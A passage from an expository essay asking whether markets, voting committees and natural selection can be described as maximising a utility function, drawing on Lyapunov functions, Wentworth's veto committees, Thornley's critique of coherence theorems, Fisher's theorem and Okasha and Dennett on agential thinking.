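Once utility has to be a function of coarse states, some processes have one and some do not. Take a process that always moves in the direction in which a quantity V falls most steeply, at a speed equal to the slope. In symbols, dx/dt = −∇V(x), where x is the state and ∇V is the slope of V. By the chain rule,

dV/dt = ∇V · dx/dt = −|∇V|²

A square is never negative, so V never rises, and it falls wherever the slope isn't zero. V is therefore a Lyapunov function, and −V behaves like a utility function over states, because it rises until the process comes to rest.

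The proof covers only smooth motion. The square-root program, for which V is (x² − 2)², moves in jumps. If it starts from 30, its first jump raises V from about 800,000 to more than 36 million.

Even smooth motion leaves much of the ranking undetermined. If a ridge separates two valleys and a ball rolls too slowly to cross it, a utility function can rank either valley above the other and still fit everything the ball does.

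If a process goes from A to B to C and back to A, no function of its state can rise at every step. Such a function u would need u(A) < u(B) < u(C) < u(A), which is impossible. We could add a lap counter to the state, so that A on the second lap differs from A on the first, and define utility as the number of steps so far. Utility would then rise at every step, but every process would count as maximising utility in this sense.

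John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, uses this to answer people who think that anything can have a utility function. In the discussion of his article *Why Subagents?* he compares preferences to an electric field. Moving an electron between two points takes the same energy by every route, so a round trip takes no net energy. A field with this property is the slope of some potential, and the great majority of possible fields lack it. If a utility function only has to rise as the process runs, though, utility functions are a little more common than the comparison suggests. Water spiralling into a drain pushes a floating cork in circles, so the flow is not the slope of any potential, but the cork keeps getting closer to the drain, and that closeness is a function that rises throughout.

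The mathematician Charles Conley proved in the 1970s that processes of a very general kind combine the slope and the cycle. The process must be a continuous flow, which means that it has no jumps and its present state determines what comes next. The possible states must form a *compact* space, which roughly means that the process can't run off to infinity or towards a missing edge. Every such flow has a Lyapunov function that falls strictly everywhere outside the flow's *recurrent part* and stays constant as the flow runs within it. A state is recurrent if the process can return to it with occasional nudges, however tiny the nudges must be.

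Suppose a particle on a round table spirals outwards and then circles the rim forever. Its distance from the rim is a Lyapunov function, which falls as the particle moves outwards and stays at zero once it reaches the rim. If we say that the particle "wants" to be at the rim, we correctly predict where it will go, but not which way it will circle once it arrives, because the function has the same value at every point on the rim.

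Conley's theorem gives every such flow a Lyapunov function, but that function need not represent a goal. A planet that repeats the same orbit forever is always in a recurrent state, so its Lyapunov function never changes, and an agent with a constant utility function would be indifferent to everything. The theorem also guarantees only that a function exists. The function may be more complicated than the process itself, in which case it satisfies the descriptive sense but not the predictive one. For a particular process, we need to know how much of its behaviour is recurrent, and some living populations do move in cycles.

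### Votes and vetoes

A group can have cyclic preferences even when each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal are choosing a holiday by majority vote. Ann ranks Cardiff first, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Ben ranks Bangkok first, then Amsterdam, then Cardiff. Cal ranks Amsterdam first, then Cardiff, then Bangkok. Ann and Cal vote for Cardiff over Bangkok, Ann and Ben for Bangkok over Amsterdam, and Ben and Cal for Amsterdam over Cardiff. This is the same cycle as before, so the group has no utility function over destinations.

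Voting this way can also cost the three friends money. If they hold tickets to Cardiff, a travel agent can offer to change them to Amsterdam for £10, then to Bangkok for another £10, then back to Cardiff for £10 more. If everyone cares more about the destination than the fee, each change gets two votes out of three. The friends end up with their original tickets and £30 less.

*Why Subagents?* describes a kind of group that avoids this loss and still has no utility function. In it, every member has a veto. *Why Not Subagents?*, a later article by Wentworth and David Lorell, has a convenient example in which the two of them share a pizza. Their utilities are:

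| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David change the topping only if both of them prefer the new one. They will switch from mushroom to pepperoni, but John vetoes switching from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes switching from anchovy to pepperoni. They also refuse both of these swaps in reverse. No series of offers can lead them in a circle, because each swap they accept raises both their utilities.

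The pair's preferences are incomplete, because their refusals to swap in either direction can't be represented as indifference. If they were, anchovy would have the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni, which would make those two equal, but both men prefer pepperoni to mushroom. The sum of their utilities, which is 3 for mushroom, 4 for anchovy and 5 for pepperoni, rises with every swap they make. It isn't the committee's utility function, though, because a committee that maximised it would swap mushroom for anchovy, and this one never does. The sum is a Lyapunov function, which only has to match the changes that happen, whereas a utility function also has to match the refusals.

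Wentworth shows that any preferences without cycles over a finite number of options match those of some committee with vetoes. The economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a similar result for lotteries. If preferences satisfy all the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms except completeness, we can represent them with a set of utility functions that must all agree before one lottery counts as better than another.

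Wentworth at first concluded that there was nothing wasteful about such a committee. He changed his mind after arguments with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, another AI researcher, which *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* reconstructs. *Why Not Subagents?* explains the problem. Suppose that without a contract, John and David would end up with mushroom 40% of the time, anchovy 30% and pepperoni 30%. Before any offers arrive, they could sign a contract in which John sometimes gives up his veto on swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David sometimes gives up his on swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. If they choose the probabilities so that each kind of swap moves 10 percentage points, they get mushroom 30% of the time, anchovy 30% and pepperoni 40%. David's expected utility rises from 1.9 to 2.0 and John's from 2.0 to 2.1. If they give up both vetoes completely, the pair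 ranks every topping and has a utility function.

Wentworth and Lorell say that their argument is not fully rigorous, and they list its weak points. John and David need to agree about which offers are likely to come up, and they have to be short-sighted when they consider each swap but far-sighted when they sign the contract. Natural optimisers face a further difficulty, because somebody has to make the contract and keep to it. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that evolution or a training algorithm could complete a system's preferences instead. That seems possible when selection acts on the system as a whole, but foxes and rabbits can't make contracts, and no outside process rewards them jointly for reaching an agreement.

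### Thornley's objection

The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks the debate started from a mistake. Writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems*, he goes through the theorems people cite and finds that none establishes that any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse for it in some respect and better in none. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem doesn't mention losses. "Dutch book" arguments show that people with certain faulty beliefs about probability will accept bets that are sure to lose money, but nothing follows about their preferences. The complete class theorem concerns bad strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

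That leaves money pumps, and Thornley concentrates on the one for completeness. Suppose a woman has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still has no preference, she has what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*. Suppose she owns the egg and a dollar. She might swap them for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she has lost a dollar for nothing.

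Thornley replies that she need only follow a simple policy, which is never to choose anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg and the dollar, she will refuse the egg alone and keep the album. She will never have to act against her preferences to follow this policy, provided she knows which offers are coming and her strict preferences are transitive. If the policy ruled out B because she had turned down something better, A, and left her with C, which she likes less than B, then C would also be worse than A. She would have foreseen that everything still on offer would be worse than A, and kept A.

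Some critics say that Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem is too narrow, and that most people use the term for any proof that links avoiding some kind of self-defeat to some kind of consistency. They may be right about the term, but this does not show that a capable agent must have complete preferences. Wentworth and Lorell's contract is a more serious challenge, because it concerns missed gains rather than losses. It works for John and David because they are two people who each end up better off. It is less clear that it applies to the woman with the egg, because nobody gains from the deal unless she is in some sense made up of an egg-lover and an album-lover.

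Shah's claim that every system can be represented as maximising expected utility is compatible with Thornley's claim that an agent with a preferential gap cannot, because they are representing different things. Shah looks for a function over histories that fits what a system does, and he would find one for the woman too. Thornley takes her preferences as given, including the fact that the extra dollar would not sway her, and finds that no function fits them. If a system has only behaviour and no preferences beyond it, Thornley's question may have no answer until we decide which of its responses to count as preferences. A system that follows his policy also has to remember what it turned down and foresee what is coming.

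### What does a market maximise?

Wentworth became interested in committees because he wanted to know the utility function of the world's financial markets. A market resembles a committee with vetoes, because nobody has to accept a trade. It also has a hidden state, which is how much money each trader has. Suppose one person drinks only tea and another drinks only coffee. Both drinks cost £1 a packet, and the two people have £100 between them. If the tea drinker has £90, the market buys 90 packets of tea and 10 of coffee. If the coffee drinker has the £90, it buys the reverse. Prices and total spending are the same in both cases, so a single buyer who made both purchases would have to be indifferent between them. But an indifferent buyer would switch to coffee if tea became a penny more expensive, while the tea drinker would keep buying tea.

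In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved a theorem about a market's *excess demand*, the amount of each good that people want to buy at given prices minus the amount they own. The theorem covers any continuous rule that assigns excess demands to prices, provided that it depends only on relative prices and that the total value of the goods people want equals the value of what they own. As long as no price gets too close to zero, there is a group of ordinary consumers, each maximising a well-behaved utility function, whose combined excess demand follows the rule. A single consumer is much more constrained. If she buys one basket when she could have afforded another that she likes less, she won't buy the second at prices at which she could afford the first. A market can violate this constraint even if everyone in it satisfies it.

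Prices can even cycle forever, as the economist Herbert Scarf found in 1960. In a version of his example, a baker owns a unit of bread and wants equal amounts of bread and cheese. A cheesemaker owns a unit of cheese and wants equal amounts of cheese and wine, and a winemaker owns a unit of wine and wants equal amounts of wine and bread. Each price changes at a rate equal to the excess demand for that good, so it falls when supply exceeds demand. Both the sum of the squares of the three prices and their product then stay constant. If the prices start at 1, 2 and 2, their squares always add up to 9 and their product is always 4. Supply equals demand only when all three prices are equal, which would make each of them √3 and their product about 5.2, so the prices never settle. They keep returning to their starting values, so no function of the prices can rise throughout the cycle.

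In one important special case, a market does maximise something. Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale studied markets in which the supply of each good is fixed and each buyer arrives with a fixed budget to spend. If doubling a buyer's basket always doubles its utility to that buyer (and the utility functions are otherwise well behaved), the market equilibrium is the division of goods that maximises

b₁ log u₁ + b₂ log u₂ + …

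where b₁ is the first buyer's budget, u₁ is the utility of what that buyer gets, and so on. For example, Ann has £60, Ben has £40, and there are 10 kilos of tea for sale. If each of them gets one unit of utility per kilo and Ann gets x kilos, the sum is 60 log x + 40 log(10 − x). It is largest when 60/x = 40/(10 − x), which gives x = 6. The market reaches the same result without anyone adding up logarithms. At £10 a kilo, Ann can afford 6 kilos and Ben can afford 4, and all the tea is sold.

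This avoids the problem of comparing one person's utility with another's. If we multiply Ann's utilities by ten, the logarithm of her utility goes up by a constant, and the best division stays the same. However, Eisenberg and Gale's function changes with the distribution of money. If £20 passes from Ann to Ben, the market maximises 40 log x + 60 log(10 − x) instead, and Ann gets 4 kilos.

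## Does natural selection maximise anything?

Like a market, natural selection maximises something in one important special case. Suppose a population contains several types that breed true, meaning that offspring always have the same type as their parent. Suppose also that each type has a fixed *fitness*, the expected number of offspring that one of its members leaves. The share of each type then follows the selection equation:

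new share = old share × fitness ÷ mean fitness

Mean fitness is the population's average fitness, and dividing by it makes the new shares add up to 1. A type becomes more common exactly when its fitness is above average.

Suppose two types have fitnesses of 1.2 and 1.0, and each makes up half the population, so mean fitness is 1.1. In the next generation the fitter type's share is 0.5 × 1.2 ÷ 1.1, or about 54.5%, and mean fitness is about 1.109. The increase of about 0.009 equals the variance in fitness divided by the original mean. Each type is 0.1 away from that mean, so the variance is 0.1² = 0.01, and the increase is 0.01 ÷ 1.1.

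The same holds for any number of types with fixed fitnesses. If pᵢ is the share of type i, wᵢ is its fitness and w̄ is the mean, then the new mean is Σpᵢwᵢ² / w̄, and so

change in mean fitness = (Σpᵢwᵢ² − w̄²) / w̄ = variance in fitness / w̄

Variance can't be negative, so mean fitness never falls, and it stops rising only when all the remaining types are equally fit. In the example, the fitter type makes up 86% of the population after ten generations, and mean fitness approaches 1.2. The negative of mean fitness is therefore a Lyapunov function for this process.

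Even in this case, fitness differs from utility. An agent that assigned utilities of 1.2 and 1.0 to two options would always take the first, and adding 1 to both numbers wouldn't change its choice. Adding 1 to both fitnesses slows selection, so that the fitter type's share rises only to 52.4%, because selection depends on the ratio between the fitnesses. For the same reason, mean fitness can rise without the population growing. An island that can feed only 1,000 animals will still have 1,000 while mean fitness, measured on this fixed scale, rises from 1.1 towards 1.2.

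### What Fisher's theorem claims

In 1930 the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. People often take it to mean that selection always increases a population's mean fitness. Paternotte (2020), in *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy*, calls this interpretation naive, because mean fitness stays constant or falls in many cases.

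On the later interpretation that Paternotte describes, the theorem covers only the part of the change in mean fitness that selection produces by changing gene frequencies while the environment stays fixed. According to the theorem, this part equals the *genetic variance* in fitness (divided by mean fitness, if generations don't overlap). Much depends on how genetic variance and the environment are defined.

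Suppose a gene has two versions, or *alleles*, A and a, and each animal inherits one copy from each parent. Animals with one A and one a have a fitness of 1.2, and all the others have a fitness of 1.0. If the two alleles are equally common and the animals mate at random, half of the animals have one of each. Half the population then has a fitness of 1.2 and half has 1.0, as in the first example, and the variance is again 0.01. But mean fitness stays at 1.1 in every generation, even though half the population is always less fit than it could be. The two alleles are equally common among the fitter animals, so neither becomes more common overall, and mating produces the same mixture again. Fisher's genetic variance counts only the fitness differences that we can predict by adding up the average effects of an animal's alleles. Here that variance is zero, so the theorem correctly predicts no increase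 in mean fitness.

Mean fitness can also fall when fitness depends on more than one gene. Suppose animals carry a single copy of each of two genes, and the combinations AB and ab have a fitness of 1.2, while Ab and aB have a fitness of 1.0. A population that is half AB and half ab has a mean fitness of 1.2. If offspring take each gene at random from one parent or the other, half of all matings are between an AB and an ab, and half of the offspring from those matings are Ab or aB. A quarter of the next generation therefore has a fitness of 1.0, and the mean falls to 1.15. Meir and Parkes (2015), in *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm*, note that the simple version of Fisher's theorem fails in general for more than one gene. Biologists have constructed examples with fixed fitnesses in which the population cycles, though this was hard to do. The population does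 settle down if selection is weak, or if each gene contributes almost separately to fitness.

### When fitness depends on the neighbours

The assumption of fixed fitnesses often fails because an animal's success depends on which other animals are around. Biologists call this *frequency dependence*. A standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. If a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing.

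Suppose 90% of animals are cooperators, they meet at random, and each one's payoff is its number of offspring. A cooperator's fitness is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and a defector's is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. Mean fitness is 0.9 × 2.7 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 2.89. By the selection equation, the share of cooperators falls to 0.9 × 2.7 ÷ 2.89, or about 84%. Both types now meet more defectors, so their fitnesses drop to about 2.52 and 4.36, and the mean to 2.82. After six generations, only 16% of the animals are cooperators and the mean is 1.45. The mean continues to fall towards 1, each animal's payoff when none cooperate.

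Fisher's theorem still holds here. If the fitnesses had stayed at 2.7 and 4.6, the change in shares would have raised the mean from 2.89 to 3.00. The theorem describes this increase of 0.11, which is again the variance divided by the mean. On this interpretation, the other animals are part of the environment, and the environment has got worse. This takes 0.19 off the mean, so the mean falls overall. The theorem shows that selection raises mean fitness when the fitnesses are held at their earlier values, but not that mean fitness rises over time.

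Natural selection can also take a population through a repeating cycle. In 1996 the biologists Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively reported such a cycle in side-blotched lizards in California, whose males have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males are aggressive and hold large territories with several females. Blue males hold smaller territories and guard their mates closely. Yellow males hold no territory but look like females, so they can sneak into other males' territories and mate there. Orange males take females from blue males, and yellow males get past orange males, who have too much territory to watch. Blue males' close guarding keeps yellow males away.

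Sinervo and Lively followed a wild population from 1990 to 1995. They mapped where males and females lived and used the overlap to estimate how many mates each kind of male could expect. A model based on these estimates predicted that the frequencies of the three colours would oscillate. In the field, blue males were common in 1991, orange males increased in 1992 and yellow males in 1993 and 1994, and by 1995 blue males were common again. Each type could invade a population of one other type when it was rare, but once it became common, the third type could invade it.

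If the lizards keep going round this cycle, no function of the three frequencies can rise all the way round, for the same reason that no price index could in Scarf's market. But six years covers only about one turn, which is too short to tell whether the cycle will last. If the swings are slowly getting smaller, the population is spiralling towards a stable mixture of colours, and its closeness to that mixture could serve as a function that rises. Either way, it would be misleading to say that selection is making male lizards better at getting mates, because orange males do better than blue ones, yellow better than orange, and blue better than yellow.

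### Genes as players in a game

Some computer scientists and biologists have looked for a less obvious quantity that selection maximises. *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution* (Chastain, Livnat and colleagues, 2012) treats a sexually reproducing population as a game in which the players are genes. Each gene's possible moves are its alleles, and it plays each allele with a probability equal to that allele's frequency in the population. All the genes receive the same payoff, the fitness of the animal that their alleles produce together.

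They assume *weak selection*, meaning that every fitness lies between 1 − s and 1 + s for some very small s, and that the alleles of different genes occur independently of each other, which is approximately true when selection is weak. They then prove that the genes follow the *multiplicative weights update algorithm*, which computer scientists use for learning from experience. An investor could use it by dividing money among several advisers and, each month, multiplying each adviser's portion by a number slightly above or below 1, depending on how good the advice had been. The selection equation changes the frequencies of alleles in the same way.

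For an allele, "how good the advice had been" means its average fitness over all the partners it meets in the population, which Chastain and colleagues call its *mixability*. In an example from Meir and Parkes, one gene has three alleles, and the first makes up 25% of the population. It does badly with most partners, and its average fitness is 0.7 when the population's mean is 1.005, so its share falls to 25% × 0.7 ÷ 1.005, or 17.4%. The second allele also starts at 25%, but its average fitness is 1.32, so its share rises to 32.8%. Without sex, the fittest combination of alleles would eventually take over, but sex breaks up combinations in each generation, so an allele benefits from working well with many partners.

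A fuller account, *Algorithms, games, and evolution* (2014), identifies what the algorithm maximises. Write the fitness of allele i in one generation as 1 + s times its *differential fitness*, and let Uᵢ be the sum of its differential fitnesses over all generations so far. If all the alleles start out equally common, their shares x₁, x₂ and so on are, to a close approximation, those that maximise

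x₁U₁ + x₂U₂ + … + H / s

where H = −(x₁ ln x₁ + x₂ ln x₂ + …) is the *entropy* of the shares. Entropy is largest when all the alleles are equally common, and it is zero when only one is left. The first part of the formula is largest when the most successful allele has the whole population, so the formula describes a compromise between past success and diversity. The paper suggests that this may help to explain why species keep so much genetic variety.

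We can test the formula on two alleles with fitnesses of 1.01 and 1.00, so that s = 0.01 and the better allele gains 1 unit of differential fitness in every generation. After 100 generations, U₁ = 100 and U₂ = 0. The shares that maximise the formula are in the ratio e^(0.01 × 100) to 1, or about 2.718 to 1, which gives the better allele 73.1%. The selection equation gives a ratio of 1.01¹⁰⁰ to 1, or about 2.705 to 1, and a share of 73.0%. After 1,000 generations, both methods give the better allele more than 99.99%. By then the part for past success has grown to about 1,000, while the entropy part can never exceed ln 2 ÷ 0.01, or about 69. Almost no diversity therefore remains in the long run if one allele is consistently better.

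The formula is also less informative than it looks, because the U's record how well each allele has done. The target therefore changes in every generation, and nobody can state it in advance. If we use logarithms of fitness instead of differential fitness, the result becomes exact and we can drop the assumption of weak selection. It then also applies to the cooperators and defectors, if we replace entropy with a measure of how close the shares are to where they started. Their shares always maximise the formula, even though their mean fitness falls in every generation, because the formula restates the selection equation and any history that obeys the equation satisfies it. The formula is like the utility function that we can write for a rock after seeing what the rock does.

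Meir and Parkes correct the argument by showing that alleles don't stay independent, even under weak selection. In their example, the second allele of one gene and the first allele of the other start out independent. If they were still independent one generation later, 16.7% of animals would have both, but only 15.8% do. Meir and Parkes then repair the argument by proving that the shares of single alleles still follow a version of the algorithm for any fitnesses and any rate of mixing.

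Meir and Parkes also correct the interpretation of the result. Algorithms of this kind are valued for having low *regret*, the difference between what a player got and what it would have got by playing its best single move throughout. They point out that low regret follows merely from the population settling down. Once the shares stop changing, all the surviving alleles of a gene must have the same average fitness, so no single one would have done better. This is true even if the population settles in a bad state.

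For example, suppose nearly every animal has ab, with a fitness of 1.01, while AB has 1.05 and the two mixed combinations have 0.97. An animal with only A or only B does worse than its neighbours. A rare AB animal does better, but when it mates with an ab, only a quarter of their young inherit AB. The population stays at ab, and regret is zero for both genes, though every animal would be fitter with AB. Meir and Parkes conclude that we shouldn't treat the maximised quantity as a special advantage of evolution with sex.

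### Organisms as maximisers

Perhaps organisms, rather than selection, maximise something. Paternotte separates two easily confused analogies. In one, nature is the maximiser, and we look for a property of the population that selection tends to increase. In the other, the individual is the maximiser, and we ask whether selection produces organisms that behave *as if* they were trying to maximise something.

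Organisms can behave like maximising agents even if selection itself does not, and vice versa. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each defector does the best it can for itself, but mean fitness still falls. Conversely, selection could increase some property of the whole population while many individuals did badly. Evidence that organisms are well adapted is therefore not evidence that selection has a goal of its own.

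The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to give the individual analogy a mathematical basis in what he calls the formal Darwinism project. He treats an organism as if it were solving an *optimisation programme*, which means choosing, from the body plans and behaviours possible for it, the one that maximises some quantity. He then proves links between such programmes and the mathematics of gene frequencies. Roughly, if the organisms in a population are all solving the programme, selection isn't changing the population, and the reverse holds under further conditions. Grafen doesn't specify the quantity in advance, but his proofs show what properties it must have.

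When organisms affect each other, it can't simply be their own number of offspring. A ground squirrel that gives an alarm call puts itself at risk to save others. W. D. Hamilton explained in the 1960s how such behaviour can evolve. If helping costs the helper c offspring and gives another animal b extra offspring, the trait spreads when

rb > c

where r is the *relatedness* of the two animals, which is ½ for full siblings. If a call costs the caller one offspring and saves three of its sister's, then ½ × 3 is greater than 1 and calling spreads. An animal that calls in these conditions behaves as if it were maximising its *inclusive fitness*, which counts effects on relatives in proportion to relatedness.

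Grafen has shown that organisms act approximately as if they maximise their inclusive fitness, provided that the effects of different animals on one another add up, which they often don't. Two wolves may bring down a moose that neither could manage alone, so the value of one wolf's help depends on whether the other helps too, and no single number can serve as b. Laurent Lehmann and François Rousset replied to Grafen in 2014 that in social settings many different quantities could play the role he gives inclusive fitness. Paternotte concludes that nothing guarantees that the individual analogy holds in general.

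The evolutionary biologist Andy Gardner thinks this kind of doubt misses the point of the analogy. In *The agent concept is a scientific tool* (2019), he argues that Fisher's theorem is important because it justifies treating the individual organism as the agent and its fitness, or its inclusive fitness when relatives interact, as the goal. A biologist can then work out the best behaviour for an agent with that goal and compare the prediction with real animals. This doesn't require any trait to be optimal, just as a physicist can use perfectly straight lines without believing that they exist.

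This is a good defence of a working method, and it gives organisms a utility function in the predictive sense. But the method's success depends on how well its predictions fit actual organisms, which no theorem can establish in advance. The defence also doesn't justify assigning a utility function to selection itself. In the defector example, we correctly predict that each animal will defect if we treat it as an agent that wants more offspring. If we instead treat selection as an agent that wants fitter animals, we wrongly predict that cooperation will last.

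### Does selection have a single purpose?

The philosopher Samir Okasha builds his book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) around a similar distinction, between two kinds of *agential thinking*. Veit (2021), in *Agential thinking*, defines this as modelling something as making a choice to achieve a goal. As Wilson explains in a review of Okasha's book, type 1 applies this thinking to the products of selection, usually organisms, as when a biologist describes a cactus's spines as its strategy for not being eaten. Type 2 applies it to selection itself, as when somebody says that Mother Nature chose the spines. Okasha thinks that type 1 is often justified but that type 2 often goes too far and causes confusion.

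In Okasha's view, *unity of purpose* justifies type 1. He explains this in *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022) by comparison with people. We can make sense of a person's actions in terms of goals only if the goals roughly fit together and the actions tend to serve them. An organism has an analogous unity when its traits evolved because they all contribute to one overall goal, its fitness.

Some organisms partly lack this unity. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry a version of the X chromosome that destroys all the sperm with a Y chromosome. The fly produces far fewer sperm, but every sperm that survives carries the X. Most of the fly's traits help it to reproduce, but this one helps only the chromosome. A liver fluke, which needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle, can make an infected ant climb to the top of a blade of grass every evening, where a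 sheep may eat it. The ant's foraging still helps it to survive, but its climbing doesn't. Okasha says a biologist who treats the fly or the ant as a fully unified agent will not understand what it does.

Selection itself seems to fare much worse by this standard. It makes foxes better at catching rabbits and rabbits better at escaping foxes. In *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, von Bülow (2014) asks what goal could make it rational to do both. He accepts that we might invent one, such as a liking for complicated machinery, but thinks it would be unconvincing and do little to help us understand evolution.

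An arms race can still serve a single goal, however. A fencing coach who wants good fencers may train two pupils against each other, making one better at attacking and the other better at defending. Dawkins proposed a goal of this sort when he said that the survival of DNA explains both the cheetah and the gazelle. But "the survival of DNA" covers many separate outcomes. A fox's genes get copied more if it catches a rabbit, while the rabbit's genes get copied more if it escapes. The coach can compare two training plans by how good they make both pupils, but nothing in natural selection makes a similar comparison across species. Selection will spread a gene that helps foxes catch rabbits regardless of its effect on the total amount of surviving DNA, even if the foxes then eat so many rabbits that both species decline.

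Even within one species, selection doesn't push in a single direction. In a population of fruit flies, it can spread both genes that help males make sperm and an X chromosome that destroys half of that sperm. It may then spread genes elsewhere in the genome that stop the X chromosome from doing so.

Wilson objects that unity of purpose comes in degrees, even in people, so Okasha's condition can't force us to give up on one kind of agent and adopt another. In some flowering plants, for example, genes in the mitochondria make the plant's male parts sterile, since mitochondria pass to the next generation only through the female parts. Okasha says sterility is a goal of those genes and can't be a goal of the plant. Wilson asks why we shouldn't say the plant tolerates some of its parts working badly, as people tolerate a good deal in themselves. If he is right, there is no sharp line at which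 a thing stops being an agent. But this gives little support to type 2 thinking, because a plant with these mitochondria still has many traits that serve its own reproduction, whereas nobody has named one outcome served by most of what selection does.

### Mother Nature and the selection stance

Dennett sees more value than Okasha does in thinking of selection as an agent, and he often writes about what Mother Nature has "recognised". One of his examples is a ground-nesting bird that pretends to have a broken wing when a predator comes near, and so leads it away from the chicks. There is a good reason for this, involving what the predator wants and can be made to believe, but the bird almost certainly hasn't worked it out. Dennett asks who did recognise the reason and answers, in a passage that von Bülow quotes, "Who else but Mother Nature herself? That is to say: nobody." He still thinks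 we would miss real patterns in evolution if we refused to think of selection as an agent.

Von Bülow agrees that physics alone would miss these patterns. But he thinks the intentional stance, which treats a system as having beliefs and desires, assumes more than is needed. He argues that beliefs are useful in explaining behaviour because they can be false. If a driver who wants to stop presses the clutch, we explain this by saying that he mistook it for the brake. We might similarly say that selection "wants" successful reproduction and "believes" that good eyesight helps. For this belief to be false, animals with worse eyesight would have to leave more offspring by luck, and keep doing so over many generations, which von Bülow considers astronomically unlikely. We therefore never need a false belief to explain why selection favoured a trait, and can say that it did so because the trait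 was useful, without attributing any beliefs to selection.

He underestimates the role of chance. In a population of 100 animals, each with one copy of each gene, a new mutation that makes no difference to fitness has a 1% chance of eventually spreading to all of them. By a standard approximation, a mutation that lowers fitness by 0.1% has a chance of about 0.9%. In a population of 10,000, the harmful mutation has practically no chance. But correcting his mistake strengthens his conclusion, because we can predict how often slightly harmful genes will spread from the size of the population and the size of the harm, and attributing mistaken beliefs to natural selection would not improve the prediction.

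Von Bülow also rejects applying what Dennett calls the *design stance* to selection. In this stance, we predict what something does by assuming that it is well designed for a purpose. An archaeologist who digs up the head of a hammer can work out the shape of the missing handle, because the two parts had to fit together. We can't make inferences like this about selection, because nobody designed it, it is slow and wasteful, and mutations don't arise because they would be useful. The fact that selection regularly improves reproduction isn't enough to make that its function, since everything regularly has some effects and would then have a function too.

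He proposes a *selection stance* instead. We treat a process as persistently filtering things for some quality, and predict that the things that remain in the long run will have a lot of it. This doesn't require a chooser, beliefs or good design. The stance also applies to immune systems, which multiply the antibodies that react best to an infection, and to animals that learn to repeat whatever earns a reward. In natural selection, the quality is reproductive success relative to others in the same population. We don't have to treat selection as an agent, though we may still have to treat the *bird* as one, or think about what the predator wants, to find out which traits contribute to that success.

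This seems the most accurate of the three descriptions, but its assumption of long-run progress is too strong. Von Bülow calls the assumption an idealisation, and it works well when fitnesses are fixed. It also correctly predicts that defectors will take over, as long as we remember that they are better only compared with the cooperators around them. For the lizards, we can expect more orange males when blue ones are common, but selection doesn't consistently favour any one colour over many generations. The selection stance would be safer if we used it only to predict what will become more common next, and worked out the long run mathematically for each case.

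Okasha is stricter than either of them. He says that Darwinism requires us to reject the idea that the process of evolution is goal-directed in any sense, although the organisms it produces may be. We could therefore require that no account of selection explain what happens by appeal to an end state that the process is trying to reach. Von Bülow's stance meets this condition, because each step depends only on which types are reproducing better at the time. Dennett's talk of Mother Nature meets it only if we can translate it into statements of that kind. He evidently thinks we can, since he says that Mother Nature is nobody.

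The remaining disagreement is about whether the metaphor does any harm. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has called agential thinking about evolution a trap, and Veit reports Dennett's complaint that Godfrey-Smith gives no examples of anyone who fell into it. One well-known candidate is the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards, who argued in 1962 that many animals limit their own breeding so that their population doesn't run out of food. We would expect this if selection favoured whatever was good for the population. Most biologists came to reject the theory because an animal that ignored the limit would usually leave more young than its restrained neighbours. Wynne-Edwards did propose a mechanism, in which groups that limit their breeding outlast groups that don't, so he was not simply misled by a metaphor. But he wrongly assumed that a benefit to the group would be enough for restraint to evolve,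 which is an easy mistake to make if we picture someone in charge of evolution.

### Whatever the process climbs

We could avoid this debate by treating the question as a matter of definition. Dawkins defined a utility function as whatever is maximised, and people discussing AI online sometimes define any process's utility function as whatever the process tends to increase. On this view, once we know what selection tends to increase, we learn nothing more by asking whether it really has that goal, just as we learn nothing more about a river by asking whether it really has the goal of reaching the sea.

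The view is consistent and clearly states the descriptive sense of having a utility function, but it gives strange results for natural selection. When fitnesses are fixed, selection increases mean fitness. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if x is the share of cooperators, mean fitness is 1 + 3x − x², which falls as x falls. Since selection always reduces x, it increases the *negative* of mean fitness. We would have to say that selection's utility function favours fit animals in one population and unfit animals in another. In the lizards, if the cycle lasts, there is no quantity that selection keeps increasing.

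Giving selection a different utility function in each population, as a defender might propose, adds no predictions. Different people also want different things, but we can often discover what a person wants from a few choices and use it to predict others. To find out which quantity selection increases in a new population, we have to know how the fitness of each type depends on the frequencies of all the others. Once we know that, we can already use the selection equation to predict what will happen next.

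The defender could instead look for a single function that covers every case. Fisher's theorem and the formula from *Algorithms, games, and evolution* both come close to providing one. Fisher's theorem holds for the defectors as well as for types with fixed fitnesses, but only because it measures improvement against the current environment and starts again when that environment changes. The formula also holds for both, but only because it includes each type's past success and has to be updated every generation. An agent with a utility function can prefer a situation a hundred generations away to its present one, but neither the theorem nor the formula gives selection a fixed standard for comparing the two.

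## Can behaviour show whether a system is an agent?

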